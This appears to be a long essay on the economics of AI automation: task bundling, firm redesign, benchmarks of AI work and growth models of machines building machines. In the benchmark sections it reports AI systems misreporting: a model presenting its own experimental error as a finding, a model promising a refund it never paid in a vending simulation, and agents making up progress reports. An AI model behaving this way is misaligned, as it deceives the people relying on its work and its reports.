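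Marginal Revolution's *The import of cross-task productivity* (2026) quotes Trammell's example of a programmer who spends half the day writing code and half debugging it. If AI takes over the writing but the programmer is only half as productive at debugging code that someone else wrote, debugging fills the whole day and the AI saves no time. The gain comes only when AI takes over debugging too, which frees the entire day. Trammell adds that Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin found much the same thing in a recent paper. In his model, workers may even keep doing tasks that a machine could do, because doing those tasks makes them better at the rest.

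Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) generalise this point in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*. They treat a job as a bundle of tasks and ask how much it costs to separate one from the rest. In a weak bundle, AI does the task on its own and the person keeps a narrower job. In a strong bundle, separating the tasks costs too much, so AI helps the person do the job without replacing them. According to a talk summary from Princeton's Bendheim Center for Finance, tasks can be costly to separate when they must happen in step, when knowledge carries over from one to the next, or when a firm can only measure their results jointly.

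Garicano's favourite example is radiology. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton predicted that AI would displace radiologists, but demand for them has since reached record levels. In an interview with Yascha Mounk, *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, Garicano says radiologists spend only 30 percent of their time reading scans. The rest includes talking to patients and consulting surgeons. If AI read every scan perfectly and nothing else changed, a radiologist could handle about 1.4 times as many cases. The rising demand shows that one can infer little about a job from a machine's ability at its best-known task. It doesn't prove that the job's tasks can't be separated, since cheaper or more useful scans could also raise demand.

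Firms also decide how to divide work between people. Demirer and colleagues assume that a job's pay reflects every skill it requires, for all the hours it takes:

cost of a job = (sum of skills) × (working time + time to hand the work over)

Suppose two one-hour tasks each require one unit of skill. One person who does both needs two units of skill for two hours, which costs 2 × 2 = 4. Two specialists cost 1 + 1 = 2, plus the time the first spends handing over, so splitting the job is cheaper only if the handover takes less than two hours. Professors wipe their own boards for the same reason. A cleaner would be cheaper per minute, but finding one in the middle of a lecture would take longer than wiping the board.

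AI can split jobs or widen them. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that a machine with standardised inputs and outputs tends to split a job, while one that works well only for someone who knows the context tends to widen it. AI that helps people pick up each other's work could change the boundaries between jobs without automating any task.

### What happens to the last human task

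These theories differ on how automation affects the work people keep. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) uses Kremer's idea that output depends on the product of task qualities, and adds a worker with a fixed amount of time. When a machine takes over one task, the worker can spend longer on the others and do them better.

For example, suppose a worker splits the day evenly between two tasks, and the quality of each equals the share of the day spent on it. The product's quality is then 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25. A machine that does one task at a quality of 0.4 is worse than the worker, who does it at 0.5, but using the machine raises the product's quality to 0.4 because the worker can spend the whole day on the other task. Giving that task to a second such machine would lower the product's quality to 0.16. Each task that machines take over can therefore make the last one harder to automate,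 because the machine would replace a person who spends the whole day on it.

Gans and Goldfarb conclude that workers' income can rise under partial automation, because better machines make the remaining human task more valuable. In Trammell's model, people keep doing the tasks that machines could do, and no one gains much until machines can do nearly everything. The results differ because Gans and Goldfarb emphasise the time that automation frees for other tasks, while Trammell emphasises the knowledge that workers lose when they stop doing a task. Both effects can occur in the same job. In Trammell's example, a programmer gains four hours for debugging but becomes half as good at it, so the two effects cancel exactly. If the loss of skill were smaller, the programmer would get more debugging done.

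Demirer and colleagues describe another outcome, in which AI does a task as part of a longer run of steps even though people do that task better. Garicano expects many jobs to resist this. The disagreement is partly about whether a person can judge the work by its final result. Someone can run a finished analysis and see whether it works, but a radiologist who never saw the patient may have no good way to check the AI's advice.

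Even if the last human task pays well, firms may need fewer people to do it. Fortune (2026) reports that Dario Amodei discussed a job that is 90 percent automated at a press briefing in May 2026 and invoked the Jevons paradox. In the original example, more efficient steam engines increased the demand for coal because people found many more uses for the engines. In Economic Innovation Group's *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Joshua Gans asks when the remaining tenth becomes a better job and when it becomes a smaller job for fewer people. In the ten-step workflow, human time per unit falls from 10 hours to 1.25, so employment falls unless sales rise at least eightfold.

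### Redesigning the firm

Most factories in the late nineteenth century ran on a single steam engine. It turned long shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried power from the shafts to each machine. Owners had to put machines close to the shafts, often on several floors, even if this meant carrying materials back and forth. The first factories to adopt electricity often replaced the engine with one large motor and kept everything else, which saved some fuel. The larger gains came when every machine got its own motor. Owners could then build on one floor, arrange machines in the order of the work and stop one without stopping the rest.

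The economic historian Paul David told this story in 1990 to explain why computers had done so little for productivity. By his figures, electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories around 1900, nearly two decades after the first public power stations opened. Their share took roughly another two decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity then surged in the 1920s.

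Electrification is good evidence that firms must reorganise before they benefit from a new technology. But the redesigned factories still employed large numbers of people, so it is not evidence that firms must remove every worker.

Automating a single job can take decades when many other parts of the firm are tied to it. In *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) studied how the telephone company AT&T replaced its switchboard operators with automatic switching. AT&T also had to adapt the many other parts of the company that were affected by how calls were connected. Even then, automatic switching was profitable only in larger markets, and it spread as the equipment improved and service areas grew.

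Changing a whole organisation is also risky. The journalist Peter Coy writes in *May Your Job Be Messy*, a discussion of a book by Garicano and his co-authors, that a firm has to change tasks, job boundaries, pay and reporting lines at the same time and cannot test each change separately.

Reorganising a single stage of production can be much easier. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) describes a stage in a motor factory where one operator ran a machine that dips circuit boards, soldered the motor cables and inspected the finished motors. These activities took 73, 163 and 84 seconds, or about 319 in total, and the operator did them one after another because soldering needed constant attention. After a robot took over the soldering, all three could run at the same time. If the robot took as long as the operator had, the stage could finish a motor about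 every 163 seconds, almost twice as fast. At that speed, the robot would have saved no time if the activities had still been done one after another. The operator still loads materials, restarts machines and inspects motors, but no longer determines how fast the stage runs.

### The firm with no people

Some people expect much larger gains if AI does all of a firm's work, including its management. The best-known description is podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's essay *What fully automated firms will look like*. Patel, who developed it with Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, is only 25 percent sure that it is roughly right. Erdil and Besiroglu have a commercial interest in the idea, because they had left Epoch AI and were launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work, when Patel interviewed them.

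In Patel's account, the main advantage of an automated firm is that it can copy its workers. Firms now spend years finding and training good people. Once an AI has the skills of an outstanding engineer, running another copy takes only computing power. A firm could copy whole teams that work well together, and computing power would replace hiring as the limit on its size. Patel imagines copies of Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, replacing the company's 30,000 middle managers, reviewing every piece of code and answering every customer.

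The copies would also share a memory. A central AI would absorb what each copy learned and create new copies that already knew it, while a human chief executive relies on meetings and summaries. Patel thinks a successful firm could even copy itself, which companies can't do today because their employees' habits and know-how don't transfer intact.

Such firms would probably become much larger. The economist Ronald Coase argued in 1937 that companies exist because organising work internally can cost less than buying each piece on the market. Near-perfect communication between copies would lower that cost further. Patel still expects a limit to their size, because a company that plans everything internally can lose track of what customers want and needs outside competition to correct it.

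A company could gain several of these advantages without automating every job. For example, it could copy its AI managers while people still drove its vans. In *Looking back from 2041*, a fictional history of the next fifteen years, the first companies without human workers appear in 2032 and are mostly gimmicks. Automated management then spreads quickly, but people keep doing many physical tasks until cheap general-purpose robots arrive in the late 2030s.

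A firm is harder to copy if it employs people, since each copy needs its own staff. But this limit weakens as each copy needs fewer people. If a firm that once needed 500 people needs only five, the same workforce can staff a hundred times as many copies. Patel's account also leaves open who checks the work. Copies of the same AI may share blind spots, in which case one copy can't reliably catch another's mistakes.

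### Whether the gains arrive suddenly

If the last person sets the pace, removing that person may release all the gains at once, depending on what the firm is short of. The next table extends the ten-step example, assuming that labour costs $40 an hour, a machine costs $2 per step and one check covers an unbroken run.

| Steps machines do | Human hours per unit | Output per human hour (by hand = 1) | Cost per unit |
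|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | $400 |
| 5 | 5.25 | 1.9 | $220 |
| 9 | 1.25 | 8 | $68 |
| 10, with a final check | 0.25 | 40 | $30 |
| 10, no person | 0 | no human limit | $20 |

For a firm that can hire as many people as it wants at $40 an hour, automation mainly matters as a way to cut costs. Automating the first nine steps saves $332 per unit, and automating the tenth saves $38. Dropping the final check, which removes the last person, saves only another $10.

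Output per human hour, by contrast, rises from 8 to 40 and then without limit. This matters when workers are scarce, as they are in the economy as a whole, where one firm can hire more people only by taking them from another. The argument for a sudden gain is therefore weak for a single firm but much stronger for a large group of workflows that together use all the available workers.

Even then, a firm may not need to remove people completely. The human time each unit requires limits output. If someone checks one unit in ten, the average checking time per unit in the example falls from 15 minutes to 1.5, and output per human hour is 400 times what it was by hand. Some human work doesn't grow with output; for example, a board that meets four times a year can oversee a firm of almost any size.

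Garicano describes such an arrangement, which he calls "robots-below", in the William Blair interview. One star consultant or trader directs many AI agents that do the work of the former junior staff. He imagines a radiologist at the top of a similar pyramid, with scans so cheap that people have one every month. But by his own figure, radiologists spend 70 percent of their time on work other than reading scans. The pyramid can become very large only if someone or something else takes over most of that work.

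Reorganising around a few people works best when mistakes do little damage and those people's work is easy to separate from the rest. It works badly when one undetected fault can destroy the product, as a failed O-ring destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, or when each customer needs a person's time. In these cases the number of people still limits output, and the gain from replacing the last person would be large.

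The pace of technical progress also affects how sudden the gains are. Demirer and colleagues follow a two-step workflow as AI quality rises from 0 to 1. Below 0.5, the firm uses no AI, and each unit of output takes 14 units of human time. Between 0.5 and about 0.92, AI does only the easier step, and human time falls slowly to 10.3. Above 0.92, AI does both steps in one run, and human time falls quickly to 4. More than half of the saving therefore comes from the last small improvement in quality. Human time doesn't drop suddenly when the firm switches, because the firm switches at the point where both arrangements take the same amount of human time. A person still checks the result, so this acceleration happens under partial automation.

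Trammell similarly argues that the gains are small at first and grow as machines take over a whole workflow. Windfall Trust's *Brief #1* interprets this as a forecast that automation may arrive later but faster. On Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen takes it as a reason why growth will at first speed up much more slowly than the power of AI models suggests, and then "all at once".

*Data-Driven Automation* gives a reason to doubt the second half of that forecast. In its model, the data that machines collect at one task can improve their work at others. If tasks can't easily replace each other and machines improve without limit as data accumulates, machines eventually do everything. But in the long run they always take over the remaining tasks slowly. Firms would then finish automating their workflows at different times, and a jump in one firm could look like steady growth in national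 statistics.

Even a firm with no employees may still be held up by people outside it. Garicano gives Mounk the example of cancer drugs. AI could design any number of new compounds, but each would still need years of clinical trials and a regulator's approval before anyone could sell it.

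## How much of a job, firm or factory AI can run today

AI can now do many tasks that would take a skilled person days, but it completes far fewer whole projects to a professional standard. The best-documented businesses it has run were small shops where people did the physical work. Some factories operate for weeks with nobody inside, but they make a narrow range of products, and people still supply, repair and reconfigure them.

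### Tasks with a clear right answer

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures how hard a task is by how long it takes a skilled person. People and AI agents attempt the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the researchers then fit a curve relating an agent's success rate to how long each task takes a person. An agent's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

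The figures up to February 2026 in the table below come from *Automating AI Research*, an essay by Anthropic co-founder Clark. The last figure comes from *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, a news report by Faisal (2026) on METR's latest update.

| Date | Model | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 4 minutes |
| 2024 | o1 | 40 minutes |
| 2025 | GPT-5.2 | 6 hours |
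| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and others | about a work week |

The horizon now doubles roughly every 3.6 months, or about tenfold a year. Even specialists have underestimated this growth. In January, Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who now works at METR, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of 2026 and gave it only a one-in-five chance of passing 40 hours. By March, she considered that forecast much too conservative (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

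The trend is more certain than any single horizon. The 95 percent confidence interval for the 12-hour figure ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. One reason for this wide range is that, as of January, METR (2026) had measured human times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and estimated the rest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that plausible errors in the human times could more than double or halve the horizons, but changed the doubling time by less than 10 percent. However, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026), tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than the next tenfold increase, to 5 hours.

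An AI with an eight-hour horizon can't necessarily do an employee's day of work. METR compares AI with a new hire or freelancer who doesn't know the project, and someone familiar with it would often finish sooner. Most jobs also involve other people and goals that no program can score. A 50 percent success rate is also an average, and reliability can vary widely between tasks. On tasks of about two hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A firm would have to check all of the agent's work unless it knew in advance which tasks the agent always gets right.

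Data from inside AI companies suggest that everyday work is much harder for AI than METR's tasks. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses figures that OpenAI and Google published on their own staff's use of AI. At an 80 percent success rate, the horizon was about nine minutes at Google and, after an adjustment, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Horizons estimated from METR's data for the same models were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. Naam based these estimates on the models' scores on a general index of benchmarks, so the exact ratios are uncertain. OpenAI also reported in November that its models do worse on the tasks employees give them than on METR's original tasks.

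METR has begun to test work that requires judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes new tasks, including designing an evaluation that METR could use in its own research. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and that the models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Still, Faisal reports that Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, while a year earlier every model was clearly below it. There are still too few of these tasks to estimate a trend.

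GDPval, which OpenAI introduced in 2025, covers a wider range of work. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own jobs, and other professionals compared the AI's output with a person's without knowing which was which. The best model at launch equalled or beat the person in just under half of the comparisons. By March 2026 OpenAI reported 83 percent for GPT-5.4. But each task came with files and instructions and required only one submission, so the AI didn't have to find out what a client wanted or revise its work after complaints.

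Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) object in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GDPval chooses fields by their share of GDP, when AI is far more valuable in some fields than others. Their benchmark has 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, law and biology, and GPT-6.2 Astra leads it. The benchmark deliberately leaves out government and real estate. Leaving them out makes sense for finding where the best models are worth their price, but not for judging whether AI could run a production chain, because a missing permit or lease can hold up a factory just as a missing chip can.

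### Whole projects and office workflows

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete paid freelance work, from architecture and animation to data analysis. The Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs built it from 240 projects worth $144,000 in total. The projects came from 358 freelancers, according to The Decoder. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, according to the Chinese outlet 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026). Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and decide whether a client would accept it.

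When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded at 2.5 percent of projects. In the middle of 2026, Claude Fable 5 succeeded at 15.8 percent, or about 38 projects, and the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.8, at 8.3 percent, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Stronger models have come out since, so the rate is probably higher now.

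Part of the increase came from a better set-up, in which a second agent criticised the work as a demanding client would and the first revised it. Fable 5 could spend up to 24 hours and $150 on each project, and the average project paid $600. If every attempt used the whole budget, each accepted project would cost about $950 in AI use, including failed attempts but not the cost of sorting the good work from the bad.

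That sorting still requires people. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and adjusted it to agree with human evaluators on older models. The judge then accepted 17.9 percent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3 percent. One project called for a bathroom design, delivered as a 3D model and a realistic picture of it. GPT-5.5's picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was malformed. To notice this, a judge has to open the file in design software and inspect it, which AI agents still do badly. If AI can't check such work, removing the last person from a workflow will be harder than removing most of the others.

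On the index's freelance projects, AI does no worse when the work takes people longer. The kind of work matters more than its length. AI can take minutes to finish digital art or coding that would take a person hours, but it fails at transcribing music, which a skilled person does quickly. These results also cast doubt on a common reading of METR's figures, that AI can take over a job once its time horizon exceeds the job's longest project.

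Office workflows fall between tasks and projects. In July 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) tested agents on company software for HR, customer service and IT support. Each request took many steps across several systems, and the agent passed only if the databases ended up in the right state. Claude Fable 5 led with 51 percent, followed by Gemini 3.5 Flash with 50. AI has since become better and faster at using ordinary software. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and takes about 40 minutes per task, compared with 65.7 percent and 75 minutes for its predecessor.

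### One organisation's own work

Epoch AI has tested whether AI could do its staff's work. Researcher Anson Ho gave AI agents three tasks from Epoch AI's record of finished work, and they failed all three. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (October 2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye extended the test to five categories of regular work, including graphic design and planning research. They graded the results against a list of requirements that an employee would have to meet. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65 percent of the requirements on average.

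All of this work would still have gone back for revision. The models did better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at open-ended ones. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into workable experiments. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22 percent of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 had many examples to follow when asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, but it produced a cluttered chart that showed too much.

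*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports on tests of those two models and four others. None of the six met the standard for employees, not even the two that rank highest on Epoch's index of AI capabilities.

A model can meet most requirements and still fail every task, just as small errors can ruin a long production process. Suppose a task has 20 requirements and the model meets each one independently with the same probability. If that probability is 65 percent, the model almost never meets all 20. At 90 percent it succeeds about one time in eight, at 97 percent about half the time, and at 99.5 percent about nine times in ten. Real requirements differ in difficulty, but the example shows how a model could go from failing most tasks to passing most of them after a fairly small improvement. This has already happened with chart-making at Epoch. Fable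 5.1 usually produced an acceptable basic chart on its first attempt, so Hong and colleagues dropped the task from the test, and Epoch now partly automates it.

Some users think software engineering has already reached this point. The newsletter Latent Space had early access to GPT-6 Astra, used more than 20 billion tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) on practical work, and called the model a fully capable AI engineer. The writers' experience is compatible with Epoch's results on research and design, because they chose their own tasks and programmers can test code by running it.

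### Businesses

Running a business means managing customers, suppliers and accounts for months. In spring 2025, in an experiment called Project Vend, Anthropic and the testing company Andon Labs let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The AI chose products, found suppliers, set prices and answered customers, while people from Andon Labs filled the shelves.

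The shop's assets fell from about $1,000 to less than $800. The AI sold metal cubes for less than it had paid, gave discounts to customers who argued for them, and ignored an offer of $100 for soft drinks that cost $15. It also asked customers to pay into an account that didn't exist and promised to deliver orders in person.

In the second phase, which Anthropic described in December 2025, newer Claude models had software for tracking customers and stock, and had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. The business spread to New York and London and mostly stopped losing money, although another AI acting as chief executive helped little. The shopkeeper remained easy to mislead. It was ready to agree to a future price for onions until someone pointed out that US law bans such contracts, and it offered someone a security job at less than the minimum wage. At the *Wall Street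 Journal*, reporters talked a similar AI into giving its stock away, and the shop lost more than $1,000.

Andon Labs also runs Vending-Bench, a simulation with no physical work. In its second version, an AI starts with $500 and manages a vending machine for a simulated year while some suppliers try to overcharge it. The best result rose from about $5,500 in November 2025 to about $8,000 in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 took the lead. Andon Labs estimated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000. Opus 4.6 made some of its money dishonestly, for example by promising a customer a refund and never paying it, which would lose a real shop customers.

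In *Wired* in November 2025, the journalist Evan Ratliff described a start-up he had created in which all the executives and employees were AI agents. They did little unless someone prompted them, and they made up progress reports about work that nobody had done. After Ratliff joked about a company outing, they exchanged more than 150 messages planning it and used up their paid credits. The company released a working web application after about three months, but only after Ratliff had limited how long the agents could talk and a human programmer had helped to set them up.

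The models in these trials are now several generations old, so their mistakes are poor evidence of what AI would do in December 2026. In November, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reported that Ethan Mollick, a business professor, had asked Fable 5.2 to start a profitable business and calls the model "almost" AGI, meaning AI with general human abilities. Clark also expects AI to become increasingly able to run companies without people. But the evidence in Clark's essay comes from coding and AI research, where it is much easier to check results than it is to check whether a shop still has its customers' trust after a year.

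### Factories and robots

Factories with no staff on site are older than modern AI. Engineers call them lights-out factories, because machines can work in the dark. The Japanese company FANUC has run one near Mount Fuji since 2001, where robots assemble other robots for up to 30 days without supervision. Xiaomi opened a phone factory in Beijing in 2024 that, according to the company, runs around the clock with no workers on its production lines. In many smaller workshops, workers load metal and set up the tools before they leave, and the machines cut parts overnight. If a tool breaks during the night, the machine may stop until someone arrives.

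These factories work because the product rarely changes and every part arrives in a known position. People design the process, bring in materials, repair equipment and rearrange the line for new products. Loose cables, fabric and soft trim are hard for machines to handle because they bend and shift. Tesla found this out in 2018, when it tried to automate much of its Model 3 assembly. Production fell far behind schedule, Elon Musk admitted that so much automation had been a mistake, and Tesla removed a complicated network of conveyor belts.

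Even factories that run without people most of the time need more workers as production expands. Suppose a factory runs 200 machines around the clock, and each needs two hours of a technician's time after every 500 hours of running. The factory needs 0.8 technicians on average at any moment, or between three and four full-time employees to cover the whole week. A hundred such factories need about 340. This is very little labour for the output, but it grows in proportion to the number of factories unless the machines become more reliable or robots do the repairs.

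General-purpose robots could do such work if they could cope with unfamiliar objects and places. By the end of 2025 they could do certain tasks for long periods. The robot developer Figure reported that its humanoid robots had worked at a BMW factory in South Carolina for eleven months, loading more than 90,000 metal parts for welding in about 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. The robots did only this job, and their forearms broke down more often than any other component. Another developer, Physical Intelligence, showed a robot making espresso for 13 hours and folding unfamiliar clothes in a home it had never been in. Both accounts come from the developers themselves.

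Work in 2026 has combined learned skills with ordinary industrial equipment, as with the robot described earlier that learned to solder cables in a motor factory. Researchers are also connecting general AI models to robots. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's research starts compounding on itself* that independent evaluators gave GPT-6 Astra control of a robot arm in September. To carry out a repair it has planned, a model still needs robot hands that can reach a stuck bolt, feel whether it is turning and avoid breaking it.

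### Missing skill, missing context or slow reorganisation

AI may do worse at whole jobs than at tasks because it lacks skills, lacks information that employees have, or works in firms that haven't reorganised around it. The failures at Epoch point mainly to a lack of skills. The model that mistook its own error for a discovery had all the information it needed, and the one that drew the cluttered chart had plenty of good examples. Reorganising the firm would not have fixed either problem.

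Project Vend gives more support to the second explanation. The shops improved once the AI had proper records and fixed procedures, but newer models arrived at the same time, so Anthropic's trial can't fully separate the two effects. Missing context also helps explain why AI does worse on employees' everyday requests than on METR's tasks, which contain all the necessary instructions. Better access to a company's files and past conversations could therefore raise AI's success rate at work even if the models themselves don't improve.

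These tests measure the quality of finished work, not how many firms use AI, so slow reorganisation can't explain low scores, though it can explain why the economy changes more slowly than the scores. Epoch began using AI to make its basic charts soon after AI became good enough, but it is a small organisation that studies AI. A hospital or carmaker would probably take much longer to hand work over to AI.

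AI can improve quickly at real work while falling further behind what one would expect from its benchmark scores. The best result on the Remote Labor Index rose about sixfold in less than a year. If the odds of success improved by the same factor again, it would reach 58 percent, though the gains from a better set-up may not repeat. Naam finds that horizons on real work at OpenAI also grew between June and October, but much more slowly than METR-based estimates predicted, so the gap widened.

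Nearly all of these measurements cover work done on a computer, where a failed attempt costs a few dollars and the AI can try again. A robot that makes a mistake during a repair can damage the machine and stop the production line. Rapid progress on freelance projects is therefore weak evidence about when a factory could run without its technicians.

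## Automating the production of machines by machines

If robots could do the technicians' work too and build more robots, the number of workers would no longer limit how many factories an economy can run. This is the starting point of the strongest argument that full automation would trigger very high growth. Such growth would need no further inventions, because machines could multiply as long as they built new ones faster than the old ones wore out. People could also keep many of their jobs, since only the production of machines would have to run without them.

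### Growth through accumulation alone

Trammell and Korinek begin with the simplest case, in which machines and people are perfect substitutes:

Y = AK + BL

In the equation Y = AK + BL, Y is total output, K is the number of machines, L is the number of workers, and B is what each worker produces. Output can be either consumed or used as new machines, so A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. The machines' output, AK, doesn't depend on the number of workers, so a shortage of workers never leaves a machine idle.

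Suppose a share s of output goes into new machines, and a share d of existing machines wears out each year. Once machines produce nearly everything, their number and total output both grow at the same rate:

growth = sA − d

Suppose half of all output becomes new machines (s = 0.5) and a tenth of the machines wear out each year (d = 0.1). If a machine's yearly output is enough to build half of another machine, growth is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.1, or 15 percent a year. If it is enough to build a whole machine, growth is 40 percent a year. Over ten years, output quadruples in the first case and rises almost thirtyfold in the second, without any improvement in the machines.

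People's output stays the same while the machines' output grows, so workers' share of income falls toward zero. If people produce half of everything at the start, they produce 5 percent once total output has risen tenfold.

The growth rate depends heavily on saving. US private investment is about 18 percent of GDP, according to Damon Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion, Part 2*. At that rate, growth would be only 8 percent with A at 1. With A at 0.5, machines would wear out faster than they could build replacements, and growth would stop. Trammell and Korinek leave open whether full automation would raise or lower saving. Investors would earn a much higher return, and more income would go to owners of capital, who now save a larger share of their income than wage earners do. But people who expect to be far richer in a few years have less reason to save.

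If A keeps rising, so does the growth rate. If A rose by 2 percent a year, it would double from 0.5 to 1 in 35 years, raising growth from 15 to 40 percent. Automated research could make this happen sooner. Output would still be finite at every date, so this is what Trammell and Korinek call a Type I growth explosion.

The machines could eventually replace workers even if they cost more at first. Suppose a robot that can do everything a worker does costs $200,000 a year to own and run, while the worker costs $70,000. If wages grow by 2 percent a year and the robot's cost doesn't change, the robot becomes cheaper after about 53 years. Trammell and Korinek argue similarly that rising wages would eventually make full automation profitable, as long as someone can build such machines at some cost. The idea that rising wages encourage automation dates back at least to the 1960s, and Robin Hanson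 later observed that it also applies to machines that can do every task. Fast progress in AI would make full automation profitable sooner.

### Why one closed chain is enough

The equation above describes an economy where machines can replace people in every industry. The stock of machines can grow just as fast if machines replace people only in the industries that make machines, while every restaurant and school still needs staff. Its growth rate is then sA − d, where s is the share of machines that build other machines.

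Trammell and Korinek take this result from Ray and Mookherjee's *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor* (2021). That paper's model has many consumer goods and separate industries for equipment, robots and education. Every industry combines equipment with tasks, and either people or robots can do each task.

Growth in this model depends on a self-replication condition. Imagine a robot factory where robots do all the tasks and equipment costs nothing. The condition holds if the factory produces more robot work than it uses. With one task in the factory and σ below 1, this means:

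ν > (1 − α)^(σ/(1 − σ))

Here ν is how much of the task one unit of robot work does, α is the weight of equipment in production, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between equipment and the task. If equipment and the task have equal weight, ν must be above 0.5 when σ is 0.5, above 0.74 when σ is 0.3, and above 0.84 when σ is 0.2. When σ is 1 or more, the condition always holds.

A low σ caps output in the weak-link model, but in the robot factory it only raises the standard that robots have to meet. Once they meet it, output has no cap, because the economy can build more of every input the factory uses.

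If robots fall short of the standard, making them still requires people, and their price rises with wages. Automation then can't overcome the economy's shortage of labour. In Ray and Mookherjee's worked example, where σ is 0.5, an economy whose robots have a ν of 0.5 or less never automates. It has no long-run growth, and workers keep half of its income.

According to Ray and Mookherjee, growth requires the condition to hold for at least one capital good in an essential industry and for the robots needed "both directly and indirectly" to produce that good, but not for every kind of machine. This is still demanding, because the robots needed indirectly include those that mine the copper and those that build the mining robots.

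This result shows that income would grow without limit in the long run if some households are patient enough to keep investing. Income would also grow without limit in an economy growing by only 1 percent a year. Whether growth would be 1 percent or 40 depends on how quickly real machines can reproduce.

### What consumers would gain and what GDP would show

More machines make people richer only if the machines help produce things people want. If machines can be built without workers but every consumer good still needs them, consumption has a ceiling when σ is below 1 in the consumer industries. With σ at 0.5 and machines accounting for 40 percent of costs, the ceiling under the weak-link formula is 1.67 times present consumption. Workers moving from machine factories to the consumer industries would raise it somewhat.

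If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling. Consumption then grows at the machine stock's growth rate multiplied by capital's share of income in the consumer industries. If that share is one third, consumption grows 5 percent a year when the machine stock grows 15 percent, and 13 percent when it grows 40 percent.

GDP growth would lie between the two rates, because US statisticians weight the growth of each kind of output by its recent share of spending. In the example with σ at 1, investment makes up a quarter of GDP if half of the machines build other machines. If the machine stock then grows by 15 percent a year, GDP grows by 7.5 percent. If the machine stock grows by 40 percent a year, doubling about every two years, GDP grows by 20 percent, which is below the 30 percent threshold for explosive growth.

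The gap is much wider when σ is below 1. Machines become so cheap relative to consumer goods that investment shrinks as a share of spending. Measured growth then falls toward zero, even if the number of machines keeps doubling. Measured at today's prices, growth would be close to that of the machine stock. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) therefore estimates physical output instead of forecasting GDP.

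Binder expects competition to keep investment in machines high even if consumption barely rises, since a country that reinvests everything soon outproduces one that reinvests half. When a reader of Binder's series asked who would be buying a car every other day, other readers answered that countries might build machines for an arms race, or to remake the world according to an ideology. There is also plenty of unmet demand. Binder estimates that giving everyone in the world the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output.

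That demand can support a machine boom only if machines can also make many of the goods people want. In Ray and Mookherjee's model, income grows without limit even though some consumer goods, such as live music or hand-made pottery, still need people, while others do not. The goods that need people become ever more expensive, and if buyers shift more of their spending to other goods, workers' share of income falls to zero.

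### Growth with a fixed amount of land

Real machines also need sites, ore and fuel. Trammell and Korinek add a resource in fixed supply, which they call land, and assume that its share of income stays constant. Growth then settles at:

growth = g/(1 − a)

Here g is productivity growth and a is the share of income paid to inputs that the economy can make more of. Today these inputs are machines, buildings and software, and a is about 0.33. If machines can replace workers, land is the only input that stays fixed. If land receives 5 percent of income, a rises to 0.95.

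The formula adds up a series of rounds. A productivity gain that raises output by 1 percent lets the economy have 1 percent more machines, which raise output by another *a* percent, which allows still more machines, and so on. When *a* is 0.33, the rounds shrink quickly and add up to a 1.5 percent rise in output, compared with 20 percent when *a* is 0.95. Productivity growth of 1.34 percent a year, which gives economic growth of 2 percent today, would give 27 percent if *a* were 0.95.

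The result is sensitive to land's share of income. Growth would be 13 percent if that share were 10 percent, and 7 percent if it were 20 percent. Growth in this version also eventually stops if productivity stops improving.

However, land would take a long time to have much effect. In the earlier economy, a machine builds one new machine a year and half of all output becomes machines. If a is 0.95 and productivity doesn't grow, then after the machine stock has grown a thousandfold, each machine still produces 71 percent as much as it did at first, and growth has slowed from 40 percent a year to 25 percent.

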